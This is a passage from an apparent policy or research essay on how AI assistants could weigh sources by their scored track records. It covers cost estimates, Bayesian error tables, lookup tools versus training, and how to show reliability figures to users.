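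Forethought estimates that scoring one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, depending on how many claims the tool examined and how thoroughly. A $100 assessment would be expensive for one reader, but if it informed a million answers, it would cost a hundredth of a cent per answer. Forethought expects the harder problems to be social, such as getting people to trust the ratings and avoiding lawsuits from people who score badly. It recommends publishing the method in full, which would help with both problems but would also make the ratings easier to game.

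People have scored some public figures' predictions by hand. *futurist predictions* gives the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3% and calls John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. *the track record of futurists seems fine* is more favorable about the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whose predictions Arb Research scored. The two reviews cover different people, so both could be right, but the choice of which futurists to include can make futurists in general look accurate or inaccurate.

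Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, including five spent collecting the material. To try to automate part of this work, a researcher found 33 predictions in a text by hand and then gave the text to a language model. The model returned 29 predictions, of which the researcher judged 23 to be valid, including two the researcher had missed. So about a fifth of what the model returned was wrong, and it missed at least ten real predictions.

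Such errors would make sources look more alike than they are, as a scorekeeper's random mistakes would. If 21% of the items in every pundit's record weren't real predictions, and the scorer marked half of them right, a gap of 20 points between two pundits would shrink to about 16. It would be worse if the model made more mistakes with some styles of writing than with others. For instance, if it counted views that a columnist quoted only to reject, the scores of careful writers who present the other side would suffer most.

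Sites that score forecasts can also make mistakes when determining outcomes. World Monitor (2026), a website that publishes forecasts and their scores, announced in October that an audit had found errors in its scoring. The site had recorded some outcomes without reading the data meant to decide them. An assistant that imported scores from such a site would also need a way to import corrections.

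### Why one number per source is not enough

Even a perfectly measured accuracy rate leaves out which mistakes a source makes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of a calculator that works out 4 × 28 + 15 as 137, when the answer is 127. By Bayes' rule, a source's answer should multiply the odds of that answer, compared with some rival answer, by

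r/((1 − r)m),

where r is how often the source is right, and m is the share of its mistakes that would produce this particular answer if the rival were true.

Suppose the calculator is right 90% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over 100 wrong answers, m is 0.01, and its report of 137 multiplies the odds of 137 over 127 by 900. But if half of its mistakes add an extra ten, m is 0.5 and the report multiplies the odds by only 18. Kawada and Kellis show that a single reliability number is enough only if a source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers.

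The point also applies to institutions. A drug agency might warn about 95% of harmful drugs and 35% of safe ones. If half of the drugs it reviews are harmful, it is right 80% of the time. Its warning multiplies the odds of harm by 0.95/0.35, or about 2.7, while its all-clear multiplies the odds of safety by 0.65/0.05, or 13. An assistant that stored only "80%" would multiply the odds by four in both cases, trusting the warnings too much and the all-clears too little. Dawid and Skene's tables of error rates preserve this difference, which is lost in RA-RAG's single score.

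In more than ten million trials on twelve models, in subjects from arithmetic to genetics, Kawada and Kellis found that a source's errors did the most damage when the model already tended to make the same errors. An assistant that learned from the web and now searches it may share popular misconceptions with the pages it finds. If two sources are equally accurate, the one whose mistakes are common misconceptions will mislead the assistant more often.

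The same information could also help a weak model and harm a strong one, so a developer can't reuse the same weights for every later model. Models also often failed to act on their own checks. In tests with logical constraints, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when a source proposed it.

### Getting the model to use the record

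Models use stated records so unevenly that a developer shouldn't rely on pasting a source's score into the prompt. A lookup tool could do the weighting in ordinary code. The assistant would send it the sources, the subject and what each source claimed. The tool would find the sources' records, discount sources that copy one another, and return a combined probability with the figures used to calculate it. If someone corrected a score, the next answer would use the new figure. The tool would still depend on the model to describe the claims correctly and to recognise that a news agency and its account on X are the same source.

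A developer could also write a rule, such as telling the model to judge a source by its record if it has at least 40 scored claims on the subject, and by its credentials otherwise. Anyone could read and dispute such a rule, which is an advantage over a hidden classifier. But a cutoff treats a source with 39 scored claims very differently from one with 40, and models don't always follow their written rules.

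The most ambitious option is to train the model on outcomes. A developer would give it thousands of past questions, each with the documents available at the time, ask for a probability, and reward it using a proper scoring rule. The model could then pick up patterns that nobody had written down, such as a finance ministry whose first growth estimates are always too high. The events would have to be more recent than the rest of the model's training data, or it could reproduce outcomes from that data instead of predicting them. It would learn only from questions that are eventually settled, which might teach it little about acetaminophen. Nobody could easily tell how much it trusts the bank's economist, and if a source suddenly became less reliable, the model might keep trusting it until the next round of training.

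A lookup tool is probably the best place to start, because outsiders can inspect its records and its mistakes are easy to fix. Training could later teach the model when to consult the tool and how much to rely on the result.

### What to show the user

A user who sees only "73% reliable" next to a name cannot tell whether the score is based on five claims or five hundred, or who did the scoring, so the figure would work much like a credential. World Monitor does better because it breaks its scores down by subject and shows how many forecasts it has judged and how many are pending.

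In the example of the blogger and the agency, the assistant could say that the two disagree, that the blogger has been right on 34 of 40 scored questions about this subject and the agency on 22 of 40, and that it estimates the chance that the blogger is right at about 65%. It could link to the scored claims, the name of whoever settled them, and the starting estimates of 50% and 70%. A user who thinks the agency should have started at 90% could then work out how much that would change the answer.

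If there is no relevant record, the assistant should say so rather than borrow a score from another subject. It should first tell the pregnant woman with a fever whether she can take acetaminophen and how sure it is. It can then tell her that nobody has scored the past drug warnings of the FDA or the obstetricians' college in a way that would help her choose between them.
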